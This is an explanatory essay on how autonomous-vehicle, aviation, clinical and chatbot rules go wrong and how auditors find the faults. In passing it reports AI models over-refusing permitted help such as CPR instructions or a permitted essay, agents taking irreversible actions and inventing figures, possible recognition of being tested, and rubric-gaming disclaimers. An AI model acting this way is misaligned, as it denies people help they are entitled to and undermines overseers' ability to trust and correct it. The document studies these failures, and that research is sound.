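Waymo's freeway recalls show how hard it can be to tell a faulty priority from faulty perception. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed such events to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This wording leaves open how many cars recognized the construction zone and entered it anyway. The June update addressed both causes by improving recognition, giving construction zones more weight against other hazards, and slowing the car when it might be in one.

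The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, then three more on 9 November. The last three followed a 6 November software update meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped driving on freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed a new recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles.

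No collisions or injuries resulted from these events, and Waymo is still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Wilkins quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which suggests perception is at least part of the problem. If so, ranking construction zones higher would not be enough, because a car can't give priority to a zone it hasn't recognised.

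An earlier recall, filed in May 2026, involved the opposite failure. On faster roads, Waymo's cars might detect a flooded lane they could not safely cross and slow down without stopping (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The fault was in the car's response, whether engineers had written that response or the car had learned it.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day as 26E086, after a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. The software may have lacked a rule for how long an instruction lasts once the person who gave it is out of sight, or it may have lost track of the officer. Waymo had completed an update for this fault on 6 November.

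### Three older cases with a documented design rule

#### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, states that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and with each change it discarded her previous movements when predicting her path.

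The NTSB found that the perception system had trouble with the pedestrian partly because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a marked crossing.

A second design decision delayed the response. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so they programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking, during which the system could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. The system detected the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, so the pause left only 0.2 seconds to brake. After the pause, the system was designed only to slow the car gradually and sound a warning if the maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

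Braking at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared for the full 1.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph, by a rough calculation that ignores brake response time. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking to prevent the two systems from interfering with each other.

The NTSB nevertheless found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had designed the pause on the assumption that the operator would be attentive, much as experts writing a medical rubric assume they are grading a colleague who wouldn't pad an answer with doubtful claims. Uber later removed the pause and changed the software to brake even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision.

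#### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mainly by General Motors, had a rule that after a collision its cars should either stay where they were or pull over to avoid blocking traffic, depending on the kind of collision. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

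In its filing for recall 23E-086, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise reported that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, also found that the car had lost track of the pedestrian after hitting her. Pulling over may be reasonable after a minor side collision, so the immediate fault lay in the car's perception. But the rule let the car move without first locating the person it had hit. A stricter rule would have made the same perception error far less harmful, and Cruise changed its software to keep its cars still in such cases.

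#### Tesla's rolling stops

The written rule is clearest in Tesla's case. From October 2020, a test version of its driver-assistance software had a feature that let cars go through some all-way-stop junctions without fully stopping. According to the filing for recall 22V-037, the car could roll through at up to 5.6 mph if the owner had enabled the feature and other conditions were met, including a speed limit of 30 mph or less on every road into the junction and no relevant cars, cyclists or pedestrians detected nearby. After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed in January 2022 to disable the feature on all 53,822 affected vehicles. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

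The car could break the law without a trained model or sensor failing. This wasn't strictly a rule error either, because the rule did what Tesla intended. Many human drivers roll through empty junctions, and Tesla had made that habit a rule, with safeguards. NHTSA objected to the intended behaviour, so checking the software against Tesla's specification would have found nothing wrong.

### A neural network that learned expert costs

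Aircraft collision avoidance shows more fully how an expert's decision becomes learned behaviour. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, recommends one of five actions when another aircraft approaches: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn, which engineers call "clear of conflict". Earlier systems for airliners chose actions using long sets of hand-written rules. In the ACAS X family, to which ACAS Xu belongs, experts instead decide how bad each outcome is, and a computer derives the actions.

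The experts give a very high cost to a near-collision and much smaller costs to unnecessary alerts and to reversing an earlier instruction. Engineers also supply a model of how aircraft move. A computer then works backwards from possible outcomes and calculates a score for every action in every situation:

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that situation $s'$ comes next. The score $Q(s,a)$ is the total expected cost if the aircraft takes action $a$ now and the best available actions afterwards. The system recommends the action with the lowest score.

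The resulting table takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for the certified computers on an aircraft. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks to reproduce an early version of the table in a few megabytes. They weighted the training to preserve the best action in each situation, not just approximate its scores. A later version used 45 small networks, each covering one combination of the previous recommendation and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

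A network can be wrong in situations that fall between those it was trained on, and testing can't cover every combination of distances, angles and speeds. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used formal verification instead. They wrote down properties the networks should have, and for each one a program either proved that no input violated it or produced an input that did. This is possible because each of a network's 300 artificial neurons either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Once the program has fixed which neurons do which, the network is a set of linear equations. There are $2^{300}$ combinations, too many to check individually, so the program considers a neuron's two cases separately only when it has to.

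One property was that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and flying towards the drone. The program proved this for all 42 networks that the researchers checked it on. It found a counterexample to another property, that after a weak left turn, with plenty of vertical separation, the network should either continue that turn or report "clear of conflict". Verification catches this kind of mistake, in which a network has learned to depart from behaviour that someone has written down.

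A wrong cost is different because the network can reproduce it perfectly. Suppose a near-collision costs 1 and the experts mean an alert to cost 0.001, but someone enters 0.01. If we ignore the other costs, the system should alert whenever a turn would cut the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. With the wrong cost, it alerts only when the turn would cut the risk by more than 1 point. In an encounter where the risk is 0.8% without a turn and 0.1% with one, it should alert but doesn't. Over 100,000 such encounters, the mistake would cause about 700 additional near-collisions. (All of these figures are invented.)

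The table would contain the mistake, and the network would match the table. The property about an aircraft directly ahead would still hold, since a turn there reduces the risk by far more than 1 point. Verification could reveal the wrong cost only if someone had written a property for the encounters where the system now gives no alert. Writing one is difficult because properties refer to the network's inputs, such as distances and angles, and it takes a separate calculation to find the inputs for which a turn would reduce the risk by 0.7 points. Engineers therefore also simulate large numbers of encounters, compare the rates of near-collisions and alerts, and adjust the costs. This can expose a wrong cost, but people must judge which balance between near-collisions and alerts is acceptable.

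A flight can still be unsafe when the costs are sound and the properties are verified, because each property covers only one recommendation. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed whole sequences of recommendations from the published networks. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate responses and another aircraft that only flies straight, and still found encounters that ended in a collision. These networks come from a research prototype, so the result doesn't show that the operational system is unsafe.

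### Turning traffic law into numbers

Traffic law is hard to encode because much of it relies on a driver's judgement. For example, California forbids following another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable and prudent", given the speeds, the traffic and the state of the road. A human driver or a judge can apply this to a wet road at night, but someone writing the rule for a program has to specify a distance.

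Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known attempt to supply one. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It turns common-sense duties, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas. The safe following distance is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

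or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate $b_f$. The rear car accelerates at rate $a$ during its response time $\rho$, and then brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph). The rear car has a response time of half a second, can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and will brake at 4 or more, and the front car can brake at 8. The first two terms give 10.4 metres, the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop, while the front car needs 25. The safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. Changing one assumption at a time, apart from the wet road, gives the following distances:

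| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 43 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 | 48 m |
| Wet road, both cars brake a quarter less hard | 54 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 | 62 m |
| Response time of one second | 63 m |

If the rear car keeps a distance of 43 metres but can brake at only 3 m/s² because its tyres are worn, it still complies with the rule. When the front car brakes as hard as it can, the rear car hits it at about 10.7 metres per second, or 24 mph. The proof that RSS prevents such a collision is still correct, but one of its assumptions is false. A developer who used the formula as a shield, or penalised a policy in training for breaking it, would teach the car to treat 43 metres as safe.

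An overly cautious assumption also causes problems, so experts can't simply choose the most pessimistic number. If an expert assumed that the rear car might brake at only 2, the required distance would be about 101 metres. On a busy road, other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to slow down each time to restore it. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that such a safety model should consider, including braking rates and response times, but doesn't fix their values. The developer has to choose them, and calibration studies show that experts tend to be too sure of their numbers.

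### Ranking rules that conflict

Even precise traffic rules sometimes conflict, as when a fallen load blocks a lane beside a solid line. Rulebooks deal with this by ranking the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule $r$ gives a possible path $x$ a violation score $r(x)$, which is zero if the path obeys the rule and grows with the seriousness of the violation. Path $x$ is at least as good as path $y$ if

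$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some higher-ranked } r' \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

A path may break one rule more seriously if this reduces the violation of a more important one. If "avoid collisions" ranks above "never cross a solid line", the car crosses the line to avoid a fallen load but otherwise stays in its lane. A weighted penalty doesn't guarantee both behaviours.

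The ranking itself can be wrong. Waymo hasn't published its planner as a ranked set of rules, but the school bus recall is consistent with this kind of error. One rule is to remain stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, and another is to keep out of the way of priority vehicles. If the priority-vehicle rule ranks higher, a car will drive past the bus when its software predicts that it is blocking the bus. If the school bus rule ranks higher, the car stays where it is even when that prediction is wrong. If neither ranks above the other, the rulebook doesn't determine whether the car stays or drives past, and some other part of the software has to. Censi and colleagues allow rules to remain unranked so that engineers or authorities can add priorities later, for instance to suit local law.

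A ranking of rules also can't correct a car's wrong facts about a scene. In the Austin incident in January, the remote worker's answer implied that no school bus was active. Driving past would then have scored zero for violations of the school bus rule, wherever that rule ranked.

Strict ranking can also produce absurd results when violations are very small. Suppose "keep 1.5 metres from parked cars" ranks above "stay in your lane", and the car can keep only 1.49 metres away without leaving its lane. Under these rules, crossing into the next lane to gain the missing centimetre is better than staying in lane. An engineer could ignore shortfalls of less than 20 centimetres, but would then have to decide whether 20 is the right number when someone might open a car door.

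## How to audit a set of rules

A rule audit checks whether the rules are right by comparing their wording with what their authors were trying to achieve, while an adherence audit checks whether a model follows that wording. Adherence is easier to measure because the wording is the standard. A rule audit can find contradictions between rules from the text alone, but finding other errors requires a standard from outside the text. Auditors rarely have a complete one, so they look for indirect signs of error, such as disagreement between readers or a sudden change in how often a rule applies.

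### Logical checks

Contradictions are the easiest errors to find, because an auditor needs only the rules and the facts they mention. Suppose a hospital gives an AI assistant two rules for new patients: "notify the guardian of any minor" and "never notify a guardian accused of abuse". Both sound sensible. A truth table lists every combination of the facts:

| Patient is a minor | Guardian accused of abuse | First rule requires | Second rule requires | Permitted action |
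|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing | Nothing | Either |
| Yes | No | Notify | Nothing | Notify |
| No | Yes | Nothing | Don't notify | Don't notify |
| Yes | Yes | Notify | Don't notify | None |

The rules conflict only when someone has accused a minor's guardian of abuse, which is also when a mistake could do the most harm. A careless check would miss this. If the auditor asks whether both rules can ever hold together, the answer is yes, since three of the four rows allow it. The auditor should instead ask whether there is a situation $s$ in which both rules apply and no action $a$ satisfies both:

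$$\exists s:\; P_1(s)\wedge P_2(s)\wedge \neg\exists a\,\big[Q_1(s,a)\wedge Q_2(s,a)\big]$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the conditions under which the rules apply, and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are what they require.

A table works for two facts, but 30 yes-or-no facts would need more than a billion rows. A program called a solver can search the possibilities without listing them all. It assumes a value for one fact, works out what follows from the rules, and continues until it finds an answer or a contradiction. When it finds a contradiction, it records the combination of values that caused it and skips every other row containing that combination. With 200 rules, an engineer can have the solver check all 19,900 pairs, but some conflicts involve three rules, such as "a doctor or nurse must phone the family", "nurses may not phone families" and "doctors may not phone families". There are about 1.3 million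 groups of three, so it is better to have the solver look for a situation in which no action satisfies all the rules. It can then identify a small group of rules that cause the conflict.

The same program can also search for situations that no rule covers and for rules that can never apply because their conditions are impossible. But it can only use facts that someone has listed. If nobody has recorded that some 16-year-olds can legally consent to their own treatment, the program won't detect that notifying their parents might breach confidentiality.

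A solver also cannot determine which of two conflicting rules should take priority. If experts make the second guardian rule an exception to the first, the contradiction disappears, but the assistant then has no duty to tell anyone that the child is in hospital. Because repairing a contradiction can create a gap, auditors should rerun the checks after every repair.

Hospitals have real conflicts of this kind. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* (Zhou, Karipineni and colleagues, 2012) describes a Boston hospital group that kept 352 rules on drug doses for patients with weak kidneys in one editing program and 244 on doses for elderly patients in another. The two sets can conflict when an elderly patient has weak kidneys. If a drug appears in both, a staff member has to decide which rule to use, with advice from experts. Putting all the rules in one program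 would make such conflicts easier to find but wouldn't prevent them.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, ran logical checks on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. A language model translated the requirements into formulas, and a solver searched them for faults. It found two redundant requirements. One requires the machine, during start-up, to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the venous line falls below a limit. Another requirement states that this pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg from the limit. The solver treats each requirement as a fact, so in its analysis the pressure can never fall far enough to trigger the alarm. An engineer who deleted the alarm for this reason would remove the protection needed if the pressure did fall. Hall and Eiers therefore treat redundancy as a reason to review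 a rule, not as proof of a fault.

They also had the model translate each of the 64 requirements into a formula five times, and for 12 requirements the formulas differed in meaning. For example, two requirements set air-detection limits for blood flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, which leaves the limit at exactly 200 unclear. The solver found the values on which the translations differed, and the model used them to write clearer versions. That model then translated each new version consistently, but an engineer still has to confirm that the new wording has the intended meaning.

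### Contradictions in prose

Translating rules into logic works best when the rules have numbers and definite conditions. A chatbot's specification relies on words such as "should" and "typically", and on exceptions that may appear several sections away, so a translation can lose much of its meaning. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) instead kept the rules in prose and used a language model to check them.

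In one audit, researchers divided the August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* into 405 rules, which form more than 80,000 pairs. To avoid checking every pair, they sorted the rules into 32 groups by topic and level of authority. Claude Opus 5 searched for contradictions. For each one it reported, it had to describe a situation in which both rules apply, explain why no answer could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the supplied context resolved the conflict. After five passes, it had reported 13 contradictions. Two reviewers confirmed five of them, and the whole search cost about $56.

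In one confirmed case, a developer asks the model to translate "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for another program to read. One rule requires the model to return only the translation, and another requires it to point out false premises. In another case, a local law requires the model to leave out some information without saying so, but the specification requires it to tell the user.

When the same model was not required to provide this evidence, it reported 221 contradictions in the same groups of rules, and the reviewers confirmed only three. When it received the entire specification in a single prompt, it reported 16, none of them real, often because it had overlooked a nearby exception. A developer who just asks a chatbot to find contradictions in a long document should expect mostly false alarms.

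The study doesn't show how many contradictions the method missed. It also compared only rules with equal authority, since OpenAI's ranking settles conflicts between rules of different rank. If the higher-ranked rule is wrong, the ranking settles the conflict in its favour, and this method won't report it.

### Disagreement between models

Auditors can also look for faults by giving models difficult questions and seeing where their answers diverge. If a specification settles a question, models trained on it should answer similarly. Zhang and colleagues used this method in the stress test whose compliance results appeared earlier.

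The researchers began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a query that forces a choice between the two values, plus two versions in which the user clearly favours one of them. One query asks whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. After removing failed attempts and near-duplicates, they had more than 300,000 queries.

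Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each query, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and the researchers used this scale to score the real answers. The disagreement on query $x$ is the larger of two standard deviations:

$$D(x)=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}}\ \text{SD}\big(r_1^{v},\dots,r_{12}^{v}\big)$$

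where $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$ on value $v$. If six models score 5 and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is the cutoff the researchers used for high disagreement. At least two models differed substantially on more than 220,000 queries, and on more than 70,000 there was marked disagreement across most of the models.

To test whether disagreement predicts faults in the specification, the researchers counted how often all five OpenAI models broke OpenAI's rules on the same query. They did so on 0.7% of the queries where those models disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. These figures use the majority verdict of three AI judges. When one judge's objection was enough to count as a violation, the second figure rose to 49.4%, so the apparent scale of the problem depends heavily on how the judges read the specification.

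One conflict the researchers found behind these shared failures was between assuming good intentions and withholding risky information. They don't report what share of the flagged queries involved a real defect. Zhang and colleagues describe thousands of cases of contradiction or ambiguity, and Xie and colleagues confirmed five contradictions, but the counts aren't comparable. One pair of conflicting rules can affect thousands of queries, ambiguity is much more common than strict contradiction, and OpenAI revised the document between the two studies. Models can also disagree because their makers trained them on different data. The choice of values and scorer may favour distinctions that matter to Claude.

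Disagreement between models can reveal missing detail in a specification even when every answer complies with it. In one case, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The judges passed all the answers, so the specification didn't distinguish a bare refusal from one that offered safer alternatives.

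The main weakness of this method is that models with the same error agree with one another. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the judges decided that the specification permits such essays. An auditor who examined only disagreements would have missed this case. Wrong rules are even harder to find, because models that have learned to follow them agree with each other and also pass the compliance check.

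Using models from several companies reduces this problem, because models from the same family share more of their biases. Berlin and Swanda, at Cisco, have models from different companies label the same conversations, and use the disagreements to improve their definitions of harmful content. An AI system traces each disagreement to a passage in the definition and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. The models then label the conversations again to check that the correction resolved the disagreement and caused no new ones.

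Even with the detailed definitions, three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disagreed 191 times on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Most of the disagreements the researchers sampled came from real ambiguities, where each model relied on a different passage of the same document. For instance, one passage might count any slur as harmful while another exempts educational material. The answer often depended on how suspicious to be of the user, which the documents did not define precisely enough.

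Small models are less helpful for this purpose. In 93% of its disagreements with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Nano had flagged too much, typically because it responded to alarming words and did not apply the exclusions. An auditor who relied on it could waste time rewriting definitions that were already clear.

### Tests of adherence

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models follow their own developers' rules. It covered 46 statements from OpenAI's specification, 49 from Anthropic's constitution and 23 from a set of Google rules, and tested each statement with 20 prompts selected from those GPT-4.1 wrote. The tests included 16 models from six companies. In the main comparison, one model from each of the three rule-writing companies answered the prompts for its own company's rules and then judged its own answers. The pass rate was 81.6% for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI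 and 64% for Google. A developer can hardly object to its own model as judge, but that judge may misunderstand a rule in the same way as the model it is judging.

One of the low scores was misleading. OpenAI's specification had a statement on preventing imminent harm that told the model to admit its lack of training, suggest safety precautions and offer only generic advice. Most models did badly on it. In emergencies, judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the statement's wording and the judges' literal reading. A model with a perfect score under these judges would have withheld the instructions, just as the consultation item would delay help for someone whose father has collapsed. If nearly every capable model breaks a rule, an auditor should reread the rule before retraining the models.

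Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, tested adherence under more pressure. They split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's specification into 197. An AI auditor held long conversations with each model and tried to make it violate the statements. They also searched for simpler failures in single replies, and checked each flagged conversation against the specification. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers can't tell how much of this came from training on the specifications, from general improvements, or from models recognising that they were being tested. The remaining failures included irreversible actions by agents and invented figures given with false precision.

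As adherence improves, wrong rules account for a larger share of the bad answers that remain. Suppose that a wrong rule governs 2% of the situations a model faces, and that an answer is bad if the model follows a wrong rule or breaks a sound one. If the model breaks rules at random at rate $v$, the share of bad answers is

$$0.02\,(1-v)+0.98\,v$$

| Violation rate | Bad answers from wrong rules | Bad answers from violations | Total |
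|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.70% | 14.70% | 16.40% |
| 2% | 1.96% | 1.96% | 3.92% |
| 0% | 2.00% | 0.00% | 2.00% |

Wrong rules cause about a tenth of the bad answers in the first row, half in the second and all of them in the third. The 2% is invented, and violation rates are probably lower in ordinary use than in tests designed to provoke violations. But better adherence cannot reduce the number of bad answers below the number that wrong rules cause. Even formal proof, as with the ACAS Xu networks, covers only the properties that someone has written down.

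### Test cases written before the rule

Software engineers often write the tests for a feature before they build it, which forces them to decide exactly what the feature should do. Basit, Baldwin and colleagues (2018), in *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories*, applied this practice to a hospital alert in Dallas. The alert was to remind emergency nurses to check that patients with a suspected stroke could swallow before giving them any medicine by mouth, because stroke can make swallowing difficult and a patient may inhale a pill.

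The team wrote tables of the alert's intended behaviour in a spreadsheet so that clinicians could review them, then turned the tables into automatic tests. All the tests failed at first because the alert didn't exist yet. During construction, one test showed that the alert would stay silent for only 2 hours, instead of the intended 24, after a nurse recorded that the patient could take medicines by mouth, so nurses would have seen needless repeats all day.

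The team next ran the alert silently on real patients, recording when it would have appeared without showing it to the nurses. They found that the alert missed cases because its rule looked only for scheduled medicines, while the emergency department often ordered medicines to be given as needed. The earlier tests had not caught this because they specified the same incomplete rule. The team corrected the test first and then the rule.

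People who write medical rubrics could work in a similar way. Before anyone drafted a criterion, physicians would describe several cases and rank possible answers to each. If one case involved a cardiac arrest, the consultation item would fail immediately because it would favour the worse answer. Someone other than the rule's author should choose some of the cases, because an author who forgets about emergencies when writing a rule will probably forget them again when choosing cases to test it.

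The hospital keeps its tests and reruns them when the software changes, which protects against accidental edits. But a test can go out of date along with its rule. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, a test that checked whether the amiodarone alert still used drug code 40 would have kept passing after the drug's code changed. A better test would order amiodarone for an imaginary patient as a doctor would today, move the date forward a year, and check that the alert appears.

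### How often a rule fires

A change in how often a rule fires can reveal a fault that no one thought to test for. Suppose an alert fires 20 times on an average day. If the firings are independent, the chance of a day with none is $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion, so a single silent day should prompt an investigation. An alert that fires once every two days on average has a 3% chance of staying silent for a week and a 0.1% chance of staying silent for two weeks. Real counts also vary with weekends and seasons, so monitoring software has to allow for these patterns.

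Gradual declines are harder to detect. If an alert appears 700 times a week and its count falls 1% every week, the weekly drop is about 7 at first, while chance alone moves the count by about 26. After a year, however, the count has fallen to about 415. Software should therefore compare each week's count with a fixed earlier period as well as with the previous week.

It also helps to divide the count by the number of patients the rule should apply to, so that a busy month doesn't look like a fault. The patient count must come from an independent source. If the hospital had used the old drug code to count its amiodarone patients, that count would have fallen along with the alerts, and the ratio could have looked normal.

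Monitoring detects changes, so it can't expose a rule that was wrong from the start and has fired at a steady rate ever since. A silent trial can find some of these errors if experts examine individual cases.

During training, engineers can track how often the model earns credit on each criterion. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, for example, the steep rise in safety disclaimers would have been a reason to reread the criteria for disclaimers. The exploitation rate tracks the verifier's mistakes and the self-internalization gap tracks the model's learning, so neither can show that a criterion is wrong.

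### Estimating how many faults remain

An auditor needs to know how many errors a review has missed. One way to estimate this is to plant known errors before the review. If reviewers find 8 of 10 planted errors and 12 real ones, they have probably found about 80% of the real errors too, which suggests 15 in total and 3 still hidden. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, and someone must remove every planted error afterwards.

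Planted errors can also test an automatic method. Hall and Eiers changed each of their 64 dialysis requirements in turn, for instance by altering a threshold or reversing an action. The original rules require the machine to disconnect the patient and sound an alarm if the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C, and one altered version required the opposite. Their system detected 63 of the 64 changes, but only by comparing each altered requirement with the original. All 64 altered sets were still logically consistent, so a consistency check alone caught none.

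Using a solver to compare two versions of a rule is more useful for reviewing edits than for finding an author's original errors, which have no correct version to compare against. The solver can produce a situation that the old and new versions treat differently. This might have exposed the accidental edit that stopped lead-test reminders for two-year-olds, by producing the case of a child who qualified for a reminder before the edit but not afterwards.

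Capture-recapture requires no planted errors. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations, and software engineers have applied it to inspections since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Suppose two people review a rule set separately. One finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 faults appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's faults. If that reviewer finds half of all faults, the 10 they found imply a total of 20:

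$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{12\times 10}{6}=20$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of faults each reviewer found, and $m$ is the number both found. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about 4 remain unfound. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An overlap of 5 would leave about 7 faults unfound, and an overlap of 7 would leave about 2.

The method assumes that the rules don't change between reviews, that every reported fault is real, and that the reviewers can tell when they have found the same fault. It also assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. The last assumption is the least realistic. Suppose there are 20 faults, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of 10 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 10 subtle ones. On average, each finds 10 faults, and they have 8.2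 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 12, which suggests that almost none remain, although about 8 do.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that capture-recapture gives underestimates in software development when its assumptions are broken, and that a correction based on experience improved the estimates. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* tested the method on real requirements documents from a university course. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they helped to decide whether a document needed another inspection. El Emam and Laitenberger describe the same use and note that researchers had done little to evaluate the method with only two inspectors.

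Reviewers of safety rules may violate the formula's assumptions more seriously than software inspectors do. Two physicians who trained on the same outdated guideline will both miss the errors it contains, so the estimate will leave those errors out. Reviewers from different fields are less likely to share such gaps. But if a pharmacist finds mainly dosing errors and an emergency doctor finds mainly missing exceptions, their lists will overlap very little and the estimate will be too high.

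### Which methods find which errors

The entries below are judgements based on how each method works, since no study has compared all the methods on one rule set. Planted errors and capture-recapture appear under expert review because they estimate how much the reviewers have missed.

| Method | Wrong rule | Incomplete rule | Contradictory rules | Stale rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical checks with a solver | No | Only gaps among the listed facts | Yes, if the translation is accurate | Only if it conflicts with a newer rule |
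| Language model searching the prose | Rarely | Rarely | Some | Only if it conflicts with a newer rule |
| Disagreement between companies' models | Rarely, because models can share the error | Often, where the wording leaves a question open | Often | Sometimes, if some models know of the change |
| Adherence tests | Only if someone questions a strange verdict | Only if someone questions a strange verdict | Sometimes, when every model fails | Rarely |
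| Test cases written before the rule | Yes, if a case covers the error | Yes, if a case covers the gap | Yes, if a case triggers both rules | Only if experts keep the cases up to date |
| Firing-rate monitoring | Not if the rate has always been the same | Sometimes, in a silent trial | Rarely | Yes, if the change affects the rate |
| Expert review, with planted errors or capture-recapture | Yes, unless the reviewers share the mistake | Yes, but subtle gaps are easy to miss | Some, but a large set has too many pairs to read | Yes, if the reviewers know what has changed |
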